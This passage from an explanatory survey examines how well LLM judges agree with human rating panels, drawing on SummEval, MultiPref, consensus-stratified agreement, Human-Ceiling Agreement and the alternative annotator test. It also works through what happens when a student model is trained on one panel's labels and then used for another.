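A better check is whether the labels vary with the thing the user wants to compare. The system that wrote the summary accounted for 18–34% of the variation in the experts' average scores but only about 1% for the crowd, which is what chance would produce, so the crowd's scores are almost useless for ranking the 16 systems. The source article accounted for 11–16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Narayanan concludes that the crowdworkers responded to properties that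 all summaries of an article share.

That can be only part of the explanation. The article and the system together account for less than a fifth of the variation in the crowd's scores, but the reliability estimate implies that about four fifths of the variation reflects agreement among the crowdworkers. Most of their agreement must therefore be about individual summaries, even though it is almost unrelated to the experts' scores, the judge's scores or the summaries' length.

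The crowdworkers may have responded to something the study didn't measure. A data error that attached their ratings to the wrong summary of the same article would also produce this pattern. Narayanan checked the copy of the dataset by reproducing published values of alpha, but swapping whole sets of ratings between summaries doesn't change alpha. Because of this possibility, SummEval is weak evidence about what crowdworkers value, but it still shows that a reliable set of labels can be the wrong test.

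Narayanan acknowledges that the study covers one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt. The two panels also followed different procedures, so the gap doesn't show that experts are better raters. Repeating the test elsewhere is difficult because few datasets include labels from two panels for the same items. Of the 13 datasets Narayanan examined, only SummEval allowed the full comparison.

MultiPref wasn't among those 13, but it also has two panels, with two crowdworkers and two experts for each pair of answers. Jha's results are much less extreme. On the 2,885 pairs where each panel was unanimous, the experts and crowdworkers gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

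Three open judges agreed slightly more with the crowd than with the experts, the reverse of the SummEval result. The gap was 4 to 7 percentage points on pairs where the judge gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped, and 2 to 4 points on all pairs. Each panel had only two raters, so a tie-breaking rule set the label whenever they disagreed, which may account for some of the difference. Together, the two studies don't support a general rule that judges agree more with experts.

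Both of MultiPref's panels ranked the six models in the same order, so the choice of panel may not matter much for comparing a few systems of clearly different quality. Jha estimates that switching panels would change this ranking 28% of the time and a ranking of ten models 86% of the time. A student model trains on individual labels, where differences between panels don't average out.

### Items on which people agree and disagree

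A single agreement figure also mixes easy items with items people disagree about. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agreed less with people on tasks where people agreed less with one another.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured this in software engineering. The data included 1,163 code summaries with three raters each, 124 pieces of code that nine raters scored for readability, and 400 commit messages (programmers' descriptions of a change) with six raters each. The study sorted the items by how much the raters agreed.

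The table shows results for how well a commit message explains the reason for a change, scored from 0 to 4. High consensus means all six people gave the same score, partial consensus means their scores were within one point of each other, and low consensus means they were further apart. All agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha.

| Consensus | Share of messages | GPT-4 with the median of six people | People with one another | One person with the median of the other five |
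|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 21.2% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Partial | 28.8% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Low | 50.0% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| All | 100% | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Comparing GPT-4's 0.75 with the 0.69 among people is unfair, because GPT-4 was compared with the median human rating, which smooths out individual quirks and is easier to match than another person's score. When He and colleagues also compared each person with a median, people scored 0.78, slightly ahead of GPT-4. In the low-consensus group, the same correction cut GPT-4's lead from 0.24 to a statistically insignificant 0.06.

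A second problem is that messages were sorted into the low-consensus group because these six people disagreed about them, so their agreement on those messages is necessarily low. GPT-4's scores played no part in the sorting, so they don't have this disadvantage.

He and colleagues used the code summaries to test how much this matters. In the low-consensus group, GPT-4-turbo led the human baseline by 0.43 at rating whether a summary covers the important content. They then put one of the three human raters in the judge's place and used the other two to select the disputed summaries. This rater led by 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries, so its lead doesn't show that it judges better than a person.

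Over all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the matching human baseline in all nine comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.30, although not every gap was statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did no better overall, and each beat the older judge in at most four of the nine comparisons. The newer models used prompts that the original researchers had picked for the older ones, so these results may understate what they can do.

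For a single score, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA):

$$\mathrm{HCA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(D_i^{\text{rnd}} - D_i)}{\sum_i w_i\,(D_i^{\text{rnd}} - C_i)}, \qquad w_i = \max(0,\ D_i^{\text{rnd}} - C_i).$$

For item $i$, $D_i$ is the judge's average distance from the individual human scores, $C_i$ is the raters' average distance from one another, and $D_i^{\text{rnd}}$ is the distance expected if the judge scored at random. A judge that scores at random gets 0, and a judge as close to the raters as they are to one another gets 1.

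Suppose people use each score from 1 to 5 equally often. If three people all give a summary a 5, random scores would differ from theirs by 2 points on average, so the item has a weight of 2. If they give it a 1, a 3 and a 5, their scores differ from one another by 2.67 points on average, which is more than random scores would differ from theirs (1.73), so the item has no weight.

This weighting is sensible for ranking judges, because disputed items contain little agreement for a judge to match. GPT-4 scored 0.87 on the commit messages in the table, but the low-consensus half of those messages had only 17% of the weight. A user whose items are mostly disputed therefore can't rely much on a good HCA.

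### How close the answers are

Judges agree with people more often when one answer is obviously better. *BlenderWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges on pairs of 3D scenes that AI agents had built. Three people compared each pair, and 147 pairs had a majority verdict. The best judge, GPT-5.6-terra, matched the majority on 83.0% of these. It matched 68.6% on the 70 pairs in which the two scenes' average scores from the three judges were less than 10 points apart out of 100. The other two judges fell from 77.6% to 58.6% and from 76.9% to 55.7%.

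These figures imply that GPT-5.6-terra was right on 74 of the 77 pairs with a larger gap (96%). Its overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on the share of close pairs. If 80% of the pairs had been close, instead of 48%, it would have scored about 74%.

The drop in agreement reflects more than how hard the pairs were for people. The judges' scores determined which pairs counted as close, so the close group includes any pair where the judges missed an obvious difference. When people called a tie, a judge agreed with them only if it gave both scenes the same score, which is unlikely on a 100-point scale. Ties are probably more common among close pairs, so they may explain some of the drop.

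*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline during the training of an AI health coach. For each of four training rounds, a practitioner ranked the coach's replies in 20 pairs. The practitioner agreed with the judge on 90% of pairs in the first round, then 80%, 65% and 75% in the later rounds. Long and colleagues suggest that the replies became harder to tell apart as the coach improved.

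Their own data support this only weakly. The fall from 90% to 65% is a difference of five pairs. Among the pairs with the largest score gaps, overall agreement was 77.5%, the same as for all pairs. Still, as a developer uses a judge to improve a summarizer, the pairs will probably get closer, so agreement measured at the start may not last.

Disagreement between panels need not follow the same pattern. In MultiPref, experts and crowdworkers disagreed about as often when the two models were closely matched as when they were far apart in quality. But this doesn't directly test whether panels disagree more when the answers are close, because two models of very different quality can give equally good answers to an easy question.

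### Matching human-to-human agreement

A common standard for a judge is that it should agree with people as often as they agree with one another. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) applies this standard to a judge that predicts which of two tutoring answers a student would prefer. Two of its authors judged 204 comparisons. The judge agreed with them 74.0% and 73.0% of the time, and they agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. The interval for the judge's average lead runs from −2.5 to 10.0 points, so the judge may be slightly worse than a person or clearly better.

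In Narayanan's study, the 32-billion-parameter judge would meet this standard on relevance, where its correlation with the experts was 0.594 and one expert's correlation with the other two was 0.595. It would fail on coherence, where the corresponding figures were 0.568 and 0.722.

A judge can agree with people as often as people agree with each other and still make very different mistakes. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a judge sorted AI responses to users' objections into four categories. Its kappa with a person was 0.52, nearly the same as the 0.54 between two people. But on responses where both people chose the same category, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. With the four categories merged into two, it matched them 85.2% of the time.

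The two kappas come from samples of different sizes, which may explain some of this. But responses with an undisputed label should be the easiest, so a developer should check them separately. The standard is also very easy to meet when people barely agree with one another.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether a judge could take the place of a member of the panel. It needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

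1. Leave out one rater. On each item, compare how well that rater and the judge match the remaining raters.
2. Calculate $\rho^f$, the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the rater, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Items where they do equally well count towards both.
3. Test whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge being cheaper than a person.
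4. Repeat this for every rater and correct for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

The allowance means that a judge could pass without outperforming anyone on the panel. Suppose that on 100 items the judge does better than a rater on 10, worse on 15 and equally well on 75. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.85 and $\rho^h$ is 0.90. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.15, the judge wins with a p-value of about 0.02 (before the correction), although it did worse than the rater. The allowance may be a fair trade for a much cheaper rater, but a pass doesn't mean that the judge is as good as a person.

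*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) used this allowance with three graduate students and 50 items for each of two tasks. On one task, its judge had an average $\rho^f$ of 0.89 and won against two of the three students, which was enough to pass.

Trying more judges also raises the chance that at least one passes. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of grading students' answers, 90 of 103 grading criteria had at least one combination of model and prompt that passed, though only 41.9% of the 5,787 combinations did. A developer who picks the best of dozens of combinations should test it again on new items, because some will have passed by luck.

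The original test requires the same people to rate all the items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their version repeatedly draws three human ratings for each item and replaces one with the judge's. If $R_h$ is the alpha of the human ratings and $R_m$ the alpha after the replacement, the judge passes when the data show with 95% confidence that

$$R_m + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > R_h.$$

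On CIFAR-10H, a set of images with known correct labels, nine set-ups were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate set-ups passed. The test therefore seems to work well when there is a right answer.

Small models without special training often failed. Even with the best of several prompts, Qwen3-8B passed on 4 of 12 datasets and Llama-3.1-8B on 2 of 12, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20.

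The main objection to both versions is that the panel sets the standard. If the raters share a mistake, a judge that makes the same mistake will pass. When alpha among the raters is below 0.1, even random labels can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

A judge can also pass with a whole panel of raters but fail with one group of them. On DICES-350, a set of conversations that people rated for safety, four judges passed with all the raters together. Gemma-3-12B also passed in each of 13 demographic groups, but the other three failed among Latinx raters. These failures could result from too little data, so they don't prove that the three judges misrepresent Latinx raters, but they are a good reason to collect more ratings from that group.

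### Accepting more than one label

Both standards assume that each rater has one right answer for each item. Rating indeterminacy means that more than one rating is defensible. A person might think that Summary B deserves either a 3 or a 4 for accuracy, or that either summary of the bridge story is acceptable. If the rating form allows only one answer, the person must choose one, and the judge may lose credit for choosing the other.

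Raters can instead mark every answer they would accept, and the judge counts as right if its verdict is among them. Narayanan describes work by Guerdan and colleagues that compares judges under these response sets and under forced choices. He and colleagues also argue that several ratings can be defensible on disputed items, but they compare the judge with the individual scores people gave.

Response sets make the test easier to pass because they accept more answers. Suppose raters accept either summary on 40 of 100 pairs and only one on the other 60. A judge that flips a coin will be right on 70% of pairs on average. Response sets can also hide a consistent preference. If a judge picks the longer summary every time both are acceptable, it is never wrong on those pairs, but it still favors systems that write long summaries. Researchers who use response sets should therefore report the coin-flip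 score and give separate results for pairs with only one acceptable answer.

### Training on one panel's labels and using the judge for another

Narayanan, Jha, and Omar and colleagues tested prompted judges, so their studies don't directly show what happens when developers train a student on one panel and use it for another, though simple arithmetic gives a rough idea.

Suppose a newspaper trains a student model on labels from its editors, who care most about accuracy, and then uses it to choose summaries for readers, who care more about coverage. The editors agree with one another on 80% of pairs, the readers agree with one another on 70%, and a typical editor agrees with a typical reader on 60%. If the student agrees with the editors on 80% of pairs, it can agree with the readers on anywhere from 40% to 80%. If its mistakes are unrelated to the readers' preferences, it agrees with them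 on 56%.

The student agrees with the editors 80% of the time, as often as the editors agree with each other. It agrees with the readers only 56% of the time, while the readers agree with each other 70% of the time. It would probably pass the alternative annotator test with a panel of editors and fail with a panel of readers.

The test could give the wrong answer with a mixed panel. If the panel has four editors and two readers, most of the remaining raters are editors whichever person the test leaves out. The student matches the editors well, so it could beat even the two readers and pass easily. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that followed the larger of two groups usually passed, and one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the panel.

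Accepting several labels would help the student if readers are happy with either summary on many pairs. This would be fair if those readers have no preference, but it could also hide the editors' preference for accuracy on pairs where a reader might have liked the fuller summary slightly more.

The safest approach is to test the student on labels from the people who will use it. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items, with at least three raters each, are often enough for their test. If the student fails but its scores for each dimension are sound, the developer may only need to change the dimensions' weights. In the bridge example, readers' ratings could give coverage enough weight for Summary B to win, with no change to the comments on either summary.

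Reweighting the dimension scores won't work if the panels score the same dimension differently. In SummEval, the correlation between experts' and crowdworkers' coherence scores was 0.04, so reweighting the experts' scores would probably do little to predict the crowdworkers'. In that case, the student model needs new training labels from the people it is meant to serve.
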